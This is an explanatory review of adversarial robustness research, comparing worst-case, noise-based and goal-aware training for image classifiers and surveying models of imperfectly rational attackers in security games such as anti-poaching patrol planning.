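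The first half depends on the scoring method. PRBench tests a model only on images that it classifies correctly before they are perturbed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model isn't meaningfully robust if it sticks to a wrong answer. That is true, but Robey and colleagues' score compares each answer with the correct label, so a model that is consistently wrong already fails. Leaving out the images it got wrong removes those failures from the total, which favours models with low clean accuracy. The effect is large enough to reverse the earlier result. Dividing Robey and colleagues' scores on the 99% test by clean accuracy gives about 97.6% for worst-case training and 94.4% for their own method.

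The following table recalculates PRBench's scores by multiplying them by clean accuracy, so that pictures the model got wrong before any perturbation count as failures. The first column gives the share of all test pictures that pass the 99% test, and the others give the average share of correct answers under uniform noise.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | 99% test, radius 0.03 | Right answers, radius 0.08 | Right answers, radius 0.10 | Right answers, radius 0.12 |
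|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 89.4% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | not reported | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Worst-case | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At the radius used in training, noise training leads worst-case training by about seven percentage points, and even standard training does better than worst-case training. But the worst-case model loses very little as the noise grows, and between 0.08 and 0.10 it overtakes the model trained on uniform noise. At 0.12 it leads that model by 13 points and matches the one trained on Gaussian noise. If the test noise is also Gaussian, the worst-case model leads the Gaussian-trained model at 0.12 by 76.7% to 65.8%.

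The comparison at 0.12 tests how well each model handles much stronger noise than it was trained on. Models given worst-case training do well on this test, which is useful if the developer doesn't know how strong the noise will be. If the strength is known, the developer could train on noise of that strength instead.

The same recalculation for ResNet-18 on other datasets shows that no method is best on all of them. At a radius of 0.12, worst-case training leads the better of the two noise methods by 51.7% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and by 60.8% to 44.0% on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. The better noise method leads by 94.1% to 88.1% on SVHN, by 52.3% to 46.4% on TinyImageNet, and by 72.0% to 58.8% on ImageNet-50.

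Whether worst-case training is worth its loss of clean accuracy seems to depend on how badly the noise hurts a model with standard training. At this radius, such a model keeps 1.3% of its right answers on CINIC-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100, but 69% on TinyImageNet, 87% on ImageNet-50 and 93% on SVHN. The extra protection outweighs the loss when the noise would otherwise turn most of the model's right answers wrong, but not when the model would keep most of them anyway.

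So a developer who needs worst-case training anyway also gets probabilistic robustness from it. But if the developer only has to deal with noise, worst-case training gives about ten points lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than noise training.

Robey and colleagues' own method also does poorly in the recalculation. PRBench's version passes the 99% test on 83.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than with either uniform-noise or standard training. Its clean accuracy was 89.9%, about four points below what Robey and colleagues reported, so the two teams' settings probably differed. Robey and colleagues' argument for withstanding most changes rather than all doesn't depend on this algorithm, but plain noise is worth trying first because it takes about a twentieth of the time.

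Two other methods in PRBench fall between these extremes. AT-PR runs several attacks on each picture and trains on the harmful change with the largest region of other harmful changes around it. Its accuracy is 86.4% on unmodified pictures and 44.0% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, but each pass through the data takes 160 seconds. KL-PGD uses an attack that moves the model's output probabilities as far as possible from those for the unmodified picture. It reaches 87.6% and 44.8%, with each pass taking 27 seconds. Ordinary worst-case training reaches 83.8% and 46.3%, so KL-PGD is almost four points better on unmodified pictures and less than two points worse against AutoAttack.

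### How well attacks stand in for noise

Safety engineers often use attacks to test systems that they don't expect anyone to attack, assuming that a model that survives an attack will also survive an accident. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, examined how much a successful attack reveals about a model's vulnerability to random noise. He made up to 700,000 random changes to each picture that a model had classified correctly, and counted the picture as a failure if any change caused an error. This still produced far fewer failures than the attacks did, except when the allowed changes were large.

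Rossolini then measured the range between random noise and a deliberate attack. His method takes the direction of a successful attack, draws random noise that leans towards it, and rescales the noise to the same size as the attack. A number κ sets how strongly the noise leans. At κ = 0 the noise has no preferred direction, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. For ImageNet pictures, Rossolini treats noise as still nearly random at a κ of about 19. The table gives his results for a 50-layer network, with changes of up to 4 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255.

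| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Error rate under nearly random noise | κ needed for a 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps (20) | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| Single step | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Rossolini's noise-aware attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

The repeated-step attack finds the most errors but predicts the effect of noise least well. It succeeds on every picture by finding very narrow regions of error, which noise almost always misses even when it is biased slightly towards them. The single-step attack is cruder and finds broader weak spots. Rossolini's own attack is designed to find these broader spots by averaging the gradient over several noisy versions of the picture at each step.

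Attacks can therefore succeed 100% of the time against a model that hardly ever fails under random noise. The recalculated results for ImageNet-50 are consistent with this. If a standard model has few failures under noise of the expected strength, worst-case training mostly removes failures that noise would never have caused.

Rossolini also found that under nearly random noise, the pictures with high error rates were mostly ones the model had already classified with low confidence. A developer who faces only such noise could send low-confidence pictures to a person for checking. This would be poor protection against an attacker, because attacks also succeed on pictures that the model classifies with high confidence.

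### Giving extreme examples less weight

PRBench's results suggest that training on attacks is useful even when the aim is to resist noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains on attacks but tries to stop the most extreme ones from dominating. It searches for harmful changes to a picture with a random walk. Each step adds noise and then moves the picture towards a higher loss, with a penalty for straying far from the original. This gives a sample of harmful changes instead of the single worst one. The method then multiplies each example's loss by a weight proportional to exp(−β × loss), so the examples with the highest losses count for less.

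On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method had almost the same clean accuracy as worst-case training, 82.4% against 82.0%. Under noise of size 0.2, it kept the right answer 80.6% of the time, against 77.0% for worst-case training, but its adversarial accuracy was much lower, at 32.5% against 45.8%. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the scores under the same noise were 67.1% and 59.0%. These scores, like PRBench's, seem to leave out pictures the model got wrong without noise, since several are higher than the model's clean accuracy. This makes little difference to the ranking because the two methods' clean accuracies are so close. Multiplying the CIFAR-100 scores by clean accuracy gives 33.5% and 29.2%.

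The weights' responsibility for the improvement is less clear. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derive a much steeper weighting and prove that, with enough samples per picture, it would completely cancel the attack's preference for harmful changes, so training would follow the same gradient as ordinary noise training. Applying the steep weights across a batch of different pictures would give the hard ones almost no weight, so in practice they use a small β, such as 0.001. At that value, a picture with a loss of 10 has only about 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero.

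When they removed the weights, the score on CIFAR-100 under noise of size 0.2 fell from 67.1% to 64.0% with the larger network but stayed at 59.8% with ResNet-18. Much of the benefit may come from the random walk, which finds less extreme perturbations than a direct search for the maximum. They also didn't compare against a model trained on plain noise, the method with the best recalculated score at the trained radius in PRBench's main example.

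## The case for modelling what the attacker wants

Average-case and probabilistic training weaken the assumed attacker but don't account for why anyone would attack. A developer can instead start from what attackers are trying to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most work on defences had skipped this step. Well over fifty recent papers had used much the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues called these "toy games" and could not connect them to any specific security concern.

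### Five kinds of allowed input

An attacker's goal largely determines which inputs they can use. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, from the most restricted attacker to the least.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
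| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a certain message or function | Spam or malicious software |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The person streaming the boxing match has to get past software that compares videos with the copyrighted original, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and don't mind obvious changes. A defence that stops only invisible changes therefore assumes that the attacker will keep changes invisible, which this attacker has no reason to do.

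Papers on defences often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against small pixel changes. Other researchers had tried many times to fool it with such changes and failed. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digit readable. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. An even cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, typically needed about six attempts to cause an error.

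Some attackers only need to submit unmodified inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Worst-case training often lowers accuracy on these inputs, so it can make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also thought it too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, one variant of worst-case training was better than no defence only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another variant was not the best choice at any share of attackers.

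### People who change their answers to get a better decision

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the attacker's aims mathematically. The paper is mostly about ordinary people who want a favourable decision, such as a school place. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books. But if a school chose pupils by the number of books their parents owned, parents could fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

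The model is a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant sees f and may change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′), to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Being accepted rather than rejected raises the first term by 2, so a rejected Contestant changes its features only if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. Jury aims to give the correct decision for the original features.

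Jury can allow for this behaviour in advance. Suppose each extra book costs 0.02, and the school would ideally admit children from homes with more than 150 books. Families will buy up to 99 books, since 100 would cost 2, which is as much as admission is worth to them. If the school publishes a threshold of 250, a family with 151 books will buy 99 more and get in, while a family with 150 won't buy any, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

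Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get close to the best possible accuracy when each set of features has a price and changing one set to another costs the difference between their prices. For costs in general, they prove that getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard.

The school gains accuracy at the families' expense, because the family with 151 books had to buy 99 more to get a place it already deserved. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) measure this in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* as social burden, the average cost to deserving people of getting a favourable decision.

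Worst-case training assumes a zero-sum game, which fits this setting badly because a good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the student. Students also don't buy books to lower their chances of admission, so the college can ignore changes that would have that effect.

Applying the model requires estimating how much it costs an attacker to make changes, and the estimate may be wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. For a spammer, the main cost of changing a message is usually lost revenue. Deleting a link, for example, is easy but may make the message worthless, whereas adding words costs almost nothing. The researchers trained their classifier with a deliberately inaccurate cost function and let the simulated spammers respond according to a different one.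 The classifier still outperformed a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignored the spammers' responses, even when the spammers changed their messages only a little.

Standard models of this kind also assume that people know the classifier exactly. Hikri and Rosenfeld note that this knowledge can help the developer, because informed people respond more predictably, but they find that revealing only part of the rule can work even better. A firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at only one must prepare for both or give up, while those already good at both have little to do. In this model the applicants are the ones who plan for the worst case, since they make an effort only if it guarantees success under every rule the firm might use.

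### Training against a set of possible goals

Ehrenberg and colleagues applied this idea to the setting of worst-case training, where an attacker makes small pixel changes to the input of a neural network. Their method, strategic training, gives the attacker a utility u(y, ŷ), which is how much they gain when the model assigns the label ŷ to an input whose true label is y. If the marketplace in the earlier example sorts products into five price bands, the seller gains from only 10 of the 20 possible mistakes.

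Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to x, and S the set of allowed changes. An attacker with utility u chooses

δ_u = the change δ in S that maximises u(y, f(x + δ))

The developer may not know u, but may be able to list the utilities that an attacker could plausibly have. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this list the incentive uncertainty set, written U. Strategic training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

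E [ maximum over u in U of L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ]

where L is the loss and E the mean over examples, as before. The maximum is now over goals, and each attacker chooses the change that serves their own goal.

If U contains every possible utility, this is the same as worst-case training. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and some change in S makes the model call a cat a dog. U contains a utility that is 1 when the model calls a cat a dog and 0 otherwise, and an attacker with that utility will cause the error. The same is true of every error that changes in S can produce. No attacker can cause any other error, so the two objectives are equal, and worst-case training amounts to assuming that the attacker might want anything.

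Removing utilities from U can only lower the maximum. Ehrenberg and colleagues use this to put the error rates of any given model in order:

clean error ≤ strategic error ≤ adversarial error

The first inequality requires that the attacker never gains from a correct answer, which is true of the price-band seller but not of the good student. The second means that a developer who can rule out some goals has an easier problem and may find a model with fewer errors.

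Strategic training keeps the alternating procedure of worst-case training but changes the attack:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures. For each one, use the true label and the utility to find the wrong labels that the attacker would gain from.
2. Search S for a change that moves the model's answer to one of those labels. If the attacker has nothing to gain from a picture, leave it as it is.
3. If U contains several utilities, use the one whose attack does the most damage.
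4. Adjust the parameters θ on the resulting pictures, as in worst-case training.

The strategic attack has to reach particular labels, which may be much harder than causing any error.

### What knowing the goal is worth

Ehrenberg and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. In one experiment, the attackers gained only if the model put a picture in the wrong broad category, for example if it labelled an animal as a vehicle. The table gives the share of pictures each model classified correctly.

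| Training | No attack | Attackers who want a change of category | Attackers who want any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Against the attackers it was trained for, the strategic model gets 6 more pictures in every 100 right than the worst-case model does. Most of this lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. The attack lowers its accuracy by 11.7 percentage points and the worst-case model's by 12.4, so the two are about equally hard to push from one category to another.

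Other researchers have reached higher clean accuracy with worst-case training, including 83.8% for the same kind of network in the PRBench comparison, so some of the 5.3-point gap may come from the training settings.

A likely reason for the rest is that the strategic model doesn't have to defend the hardest boundaries. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and worst-case training has to protect against all 90 possible mistakes among these ten classes. If animals and vehicles are the two categories, 42 of those mistakes stay within a category and gain the attacker nothing. They include mistaking a cat for a dog, which takes a much smaller change to the image than mistaking a cat for a truck.

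Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that even rough knowledge of the attacker's goals can help, but that the benefit depends on how those goals relate to the structure of the task. If the attacker wanted the mistakes that are easiest to cause, ruling out the others would help the developer little. The gains were also smaller on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

The last column of the table shows the risk. If the attackers turn out to want any error, the strategic model gets 12.1 fewer pictures in every 100 right than the worst-case model. Suppose someone attacks every picture, and a share p of the attackers want any error while the rest want a change of category. Strategic training then gives higher accuracy as long as

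6.0 × (1 − p) > 12.1 × p

which means that p must be below about 33%. If some pictures face no attack, strategic training can tolerate a larger share of such attackers, because it also has higher clean accuracy.

### Guarantees against selected mistakes

The idea of defending only against some mistakes is older than strategic training. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argued that only certain errors have value to an attacker. Their method uses a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each pair of true and wrong labels. The training objective adds a penalty only for mistakes that have a nonzero cost and that the method can't prove impossible. Its calculations are practical only for fairly small networks.

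Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this to larger ones. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough lead, no small change to the input can overturn it. The length of change that the model can provably withstand is

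(σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where σ is the size of the noise, p_A is the share of copies with the winning label and p_B is the share with its closest rival. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Xin and colleagues count only rivals that would be a costly mistake, which can make p_B much smaller.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives 70% of a picture's copies the correct label, 25% a harmless wrong label and 2% a harmful one. The ordinary guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 0.30, while a guarantee against only the harmful label covers changes up to about 0.64.

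Training for the selected mistakes helps further. When only one kind of mistake mattered on CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues' method guaranteed 92.4% of the relevant pictures against changes of length 0.5. The best general-purpose method they tried guaranteed 58.0%, with slightly lower overall accuracy. Much of this gain doesn't need the new method, because giving more weight to the relevant pictures in an existing method raised the figure to 80.4%. When every mistake on one class of pictures mattered, the new method scored 54.8%, compared with 27.3% for the best general-purpose method.

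A cost matrix records how much each mistake harms the developer, which can differ from the attacker's utility, or how much the attacker gains from it. Xin and colleagues treat a zero in the matrix as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that mistake. In one of their experiments, on pictures of skin lesions, the matrix weights calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the opposite mistake. That ratio reflects which mistake is worse for patients, but an insurance fraudster might prefer to have a benign lesion called malignant. The developer needs the attacker's utility to predict an attack and the cost matrix to decide how much effort to put into stopping it.

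### When the developer guesses the goal wrongly

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested misspecification by training a model against one utility and attacking it with another. The danger is greatest when the attacker wants exactly the mistakes that training ignored, and they tested this case with an attacker who knows which wrong labels the model has no defence against.

They hedge by giving the attacker a different goal from the one the developer expects in a small share ε of the training attacks. The model then gets some practice resisting mistakes that the developer thought no attacker would want it to make. A larger ε protects more against a wrong guess about the attacker's goal, but loses more of the advantage when the guess is right. Hardt and colleagues hedged similarly in their spam experiment by blending their classifier with the standard one, and found that the mixture was more accurate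 over a wide range of conditions.

A developer can gain a lot from knowing the attacker's goal, as the example of two defences shows. Defence A loses 6 if the attacker picks option 1 and 1 if they pick option 2 or 3, while defence B always loses 4. Suppose option 1 makes a malware detector flag a harmless program, which brings the attacker nothing. The attacker will then pick option 2 or 3, so A loses 1 and B loses 4. A is the better defence here even if the attacker knows everything about the system and searches it perfectly.

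Even if the developer may be wrong about the attacker's goal, A is still better as long as the chance that the attacker wants option 1 is below the 60% threshold found earlier. Knowing the goal gives the developer a reason to think this chance is low, whereas hoping attackers won't find option 1 does not.

That reason is also compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. A malware author who read the published utility used in training would learn that the detector is easy to fool into flagging harmless programs, but would gain nothing from fooling it that way. The defence relies on the attacker's interests, which don't change when the design leaks. The leak could attract a different attacker, though, such as a competitor who wants the detector to raise false alarms until its customers switch it off.

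Developers can also learn about attackers' goals from past attacks, and Ehrenberg and colleagues consider inferring utilities this way. Records of these attacks cover only people who have already attacked, and, as with the clumsily disguised spam, they don't show why an attacker didn't use a better option.

All of these models still assume that the attacker maximises something. Hardt and colleagues' Contestant always gives up 1.99 for acceptance and never gives up 2.01. Strategic training changes the attacker's goal but still assumes that they always take the most valuable label within reach. A real attacker may misjudge the options and pick one that gains them nothing, such as option 1, which would still give defence A a loss of 6.

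## The case for modelling attackers who choose imperfectly

A defence built around an attacker's goals can fail badly if the attacker makes a mistake. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a defender commits to one of two strategies and an attacker then picks one of two responses. The attacker gains 1 from the good response and 0.9 from the poor one, whatever the defender does. The table shows what the defender gains.

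| | Attacker picks the good response | Attacker picks the poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Strategy 2 | 1.1 | −99 |

Strategy 2 is better by 0.2 against a maximiser, who always picks the good response. Against other attackers, it is better only if they pick the poor response less than about once in 1,000 times. An attacker gives up just 0.1 by picking the poor response, a difference that a person could easily overlook.

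The defender needs to know how often attackers make mistakes of a given size. Most of the evidence comes from security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker studies the plan before choosing which target to attack. Agencies have used these games to plan security at Los Angeles airport and to assign US air marshals (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015, *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*).

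### How quantal response works

Under quantal response, the probability that an attacker picks an option is proportional to exp(λ × its utility), where λ is the rationality parameter, zero for random choice and infinite for a maximiser. If Uᵢ is the attacker's utility from option i, then:

probability of option i = exp(λUᵢ) / [ sum over all options j of exp(λUⱼ) ]

The ratio of option i's probability to option j's is exp(λ(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)), so the odds depend only on the difference in their utilities. Small mistakes are therefore more common than large ones.

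Wu and colleagues cite experiments on people that yielded an estimate of 7.6 for λ, and others that yielded estimates between 4 and 16, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. At 7.6, the attacker in their example would pick the poor response 32% of the time. Strategy 2 would then lose about 31 on average, while strategy 1 would gain about 32. Strategy 2 is better only if λ is above 69.

The same formula describes an attacker who misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and always picks the one that looks best. It can therefore represent an attacker who chooses carelessly or one who is careful but poorly informed.

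### How imperfect the attacker has to be

Suppose an attacker who faces defence A or B wants to do damage, so that the utility of each option is the loss it causes. Against A, that is 6 for option 1 and 1 for each of the other two, so the probability p of option 1 is

p = exp(6λ) / [ exp(6λ) + 2 exp(λ) ] = 1 / [ 1 + 2 exp(−5λ) ]

A is the better defence when p is below the 60% threshold found earlier. Putting the formula for p into this condition gives

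1 + 2 exp(−5λ) > 5/3

exp(−5λ) > 1/3

λ < ln(3)/5 ≈ 0.22

So A is better while λ is below about 0.22, and B is better above it.

| λ | Chance of option 1 against A | Average loss with A | Average loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.67 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 3.26 | 4 |
| 0.22 | 60% | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 5.29 | 4 |
| 1 | 99% | 5.93 | 4 |

The value of λ depends on the units of utility. If every loss in the example doubled, the threshold would halve. The losses here span 5 units, so putting them on a scale from 0 to 1 raises the threshold to ln(3), or about 1.1. On such a scale, people in the experiments that Wu and colleagues cite had a λ of at least 4. An attacker with a λ of 4 would pick option 1 about 96% of the time, so B would be a much better defence.

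Quantal response therefore gives little support to defence A when its weak point is this obvious. The model has more effect when several options have similar value to the attacker. This is common in security games, because a defender who plans for a maximiser often spreads the guards so that several targets are equally attractive. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) points out that the standard solution also assumes that the attacker settles ties in the defender's favour. People may not do that, and they may not notice small differences in value.

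### Limiting the cost of a mistake without predicting it

In a typical security game, the attacker receives a reward for attacking an unguarded target and a penalty for attacking a guarded one. A target's coverage is the probability that it is guarded. For example, a target with a reward of 8, a penalty of −4 and 25% coverage is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 to the attacker on average. The defender has separate rewards and penalties, so the target the attacker most wants to hit may not be the one the defender most wants to protect.

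Pita and colleagues wanted a defence that would tolerate mistakes without requiring a model of how people make them. An earlier method, COBRA, prepared for any choice within a fixed margin of the attacker's best option, but it gave no protection against choices just outside the margin. Their own method, MATCH, has no such cut-off. It looks for the plan that is best for the defender if the attacker chooses perfectly, subject to a limit for every other target:

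defender's extra loss from the attacker's mistake ≤ β × attacker's own loss from it

With β = 1, if the attacker loses half a point by making a mistake, the defender may lose at most half a point more than planned. With β = 0, the defender gets the same guarantee as from planning for the worst case. When β is very large, the limit no longer matters, and the plan is the standard one against an attacker who always maximises their payoff.

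For the two defences, this amounts to scoring each option as the developer's loss minus β times what the attacker gives up by picking it, then choosing the defence whose highest score is lower. Suppose option 1 brings a malware author nothing, while options 2 and 3 bring 3 units. With β = 1, option 1 scores 6 − 3 = 3 against defence A, so A is better than B, whose highest score is 4. If options 2 and 3 bring only 1 unit, option 1 scores 5 and B is better, because the attacker now gives up little enough by choosing option 1 that the developer should worry about it.

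In a zero-sum game, where the attacker's gain equals the developer's loss, MATCH always picks B. The attacker's mistakes can only help the developer, so there are no losses from them to limit. In such a game, a developer models mistakes to save on defences. If the game is not zero-sum, modelling them may also be necessary for safety, as strategy 2 shows.

### Experiments with people

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a defence designed for quantal response. They recruited 363 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and these players completed 8,823 games in total. In each game, the player attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards. Players saw the coverage of every gate and both sides' rewards and penalties, and they earned or lost 15 cents for each point in a sample of their games.

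Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than the quantal response defence in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The quantal response model also predicted people's choices badly, with a statistical test rejecting its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets.

One possible explanation was a poor estimate of λ, so Pita and colleagues estimated it again for 15 of the sets and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 people played against the revised defences, MATCH was still significantly better in 8 sets and worse in none. However, all 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had already won, so the comparison favoured MATCH. The wide range of estimates is a bigger problem for quantal response, because a defender can't safely reuse a value of λ from one situation in another.

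Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal response formula but replaced the attacker's expected value with a simpler score:

score of a target = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

This model is called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. λ can be set to 1 because the weights already determine how strongly people respond to the score. Fitting the model to 33 people's choices in ten games gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage reduce the odds of an attack on a target to 37% of their previous value, and the reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to cancel the effect.

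A rational gambler wouldn't add these quantities together, because the chance of getting caught matters more when the penalty is higher. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb instead. SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 payoff sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the score lowered SUQR's figure to 44%.

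They then tested defences in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. The table shows how often the SUQR defence was significantly better or worse than an alternative across 22 sets of payoffs. A maximiser defence is designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

| Players and game | Alternative | SUQR better | No clear difference | SUQR worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
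| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH adjusted using SUQR | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Maximiser defence | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The clearest result is against the maximiser defence. Even the experts, 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, didn't choose as a maximiser would. Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary quantal response to measure rationality and estimated λ at 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. At these values, if one of two targets is worth a point more than the other, an expert picks the better one about 71% of the time and an online worker about 68%.

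SUQR's advantage over MATCH is less well established. It shrank when the players or the number of targets changed, and grew again after Nguyen and colleagues refitted SUQR's weights to 388 choices from the larger game. The adjusted version of MATCH did nearly as well as SUQR, although it used SUQR to set its limits. The competing defences also differed a good deal on the 22 sets of payoffs, so the choice between them would matter less in a typical game.

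These experiments test only one part of an attacker's task. Players saw every payoff and probability on the screen, which real attackers have to guess. Players also had to pass two very easy games before their results counted, which removed the most careless ones.

### When the fitted model is wrong

Repeated games can make the fitted weights misleading. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes experiments in which players acted as poachers over several rounds. When researchers fitted SUQR to the results, the weight on coverage was positive every time. A defender who trusted it would have concluded that adding guards to a target makes an attack there more likely, but the players were choosing targets with moderate to very low coverage.

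The researchers corrected this with a model called SHARP, which assumes people may misjudge probabilities. In the best-fitting version, people gave too much weight to high probabilities and too little to low and medium ones. Prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk, predicts the reverse. SHARP also accounts for experience, because players tended to return to the kinds of target where they had succeeded and avoid those where they had failed.

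*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* likewise found that people misjudge probabilities in a different way than prospect theory describes, though combining the theory with SUQR improved predictions. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, say there is no consensus on which model of human bias is most accurate. They trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past games without choosing a bias model. They tested it on 90 computer-generated games with simulated attackers and gave the network 5,000 examples for each game, far more than Nguyen and colleagues had from people.

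Some apparent mistakes may be sensible for a person with limited memory. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, had online workers play a poacher for 100 rounds against a computerised ranger. Most visited each site in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there, which is called probability matching. Simulated poachers with little memory behaved similarly, and they often did better if they matched probabilities or gave extra weight to the places where the ranger had caught them. If limited memory explains the human players' behaviour, that behaviour could change once they kept written records or used a computer.

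### Poachers in the field

Wildlife protection offers a test of models of imperfect attackers outside the laboratory. Poachers attack often, which produces data. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers also generally spend less time studying the defences than someone planning a single large attack would. The best-known system, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), predicts where poachers will strike and plans ranger patrols. Rangers in south-east Asia used an early version that relied on SUQR.

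*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) explains that SUQR fell short because it assumed that rangers find every sign of poaching, that poachers' past attacks don't affect their next ones, and that the number of poachers is known. The paper's replacement model, also called CAPTURE, first estimates the chance of an attack in each square kilometre and then the chance that rangers would notice it. It keeps a formula similar to quantal response but includes previous attacks and more features of the land.

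They tested CAPTURE and SUQR on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A model's score was the probability that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen place where rangers found poaching than to one where they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For poaching of large animals such as elephants, SUQR scored 0.575 and CAPTURE about 0.75. A version of CAPTURE that left out past attacks still scored 0.71, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as allowing for snares that rangers miss. SUQR's low score may therefore be due to poor data as much as to a poor theory of choice.

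CAPTURE's patrol plans also did better in simulations than plans made for the worst case. But the simulated poachers followed the CAPTURE model, which gave its plans an advantage they might not have against real poachers.

A year later, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) abandoned this kind of model in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*. Their system, INTERCEPT, combines the votes of five decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about features such as terrain and distance from a road. They compared 41 models on data from the same park. In the table, precision is the share of predicted attack sites where rangers recorded an attack, recall is the share of recorded attack sites that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two.

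| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | F1, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 | F1, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| One decision tree | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

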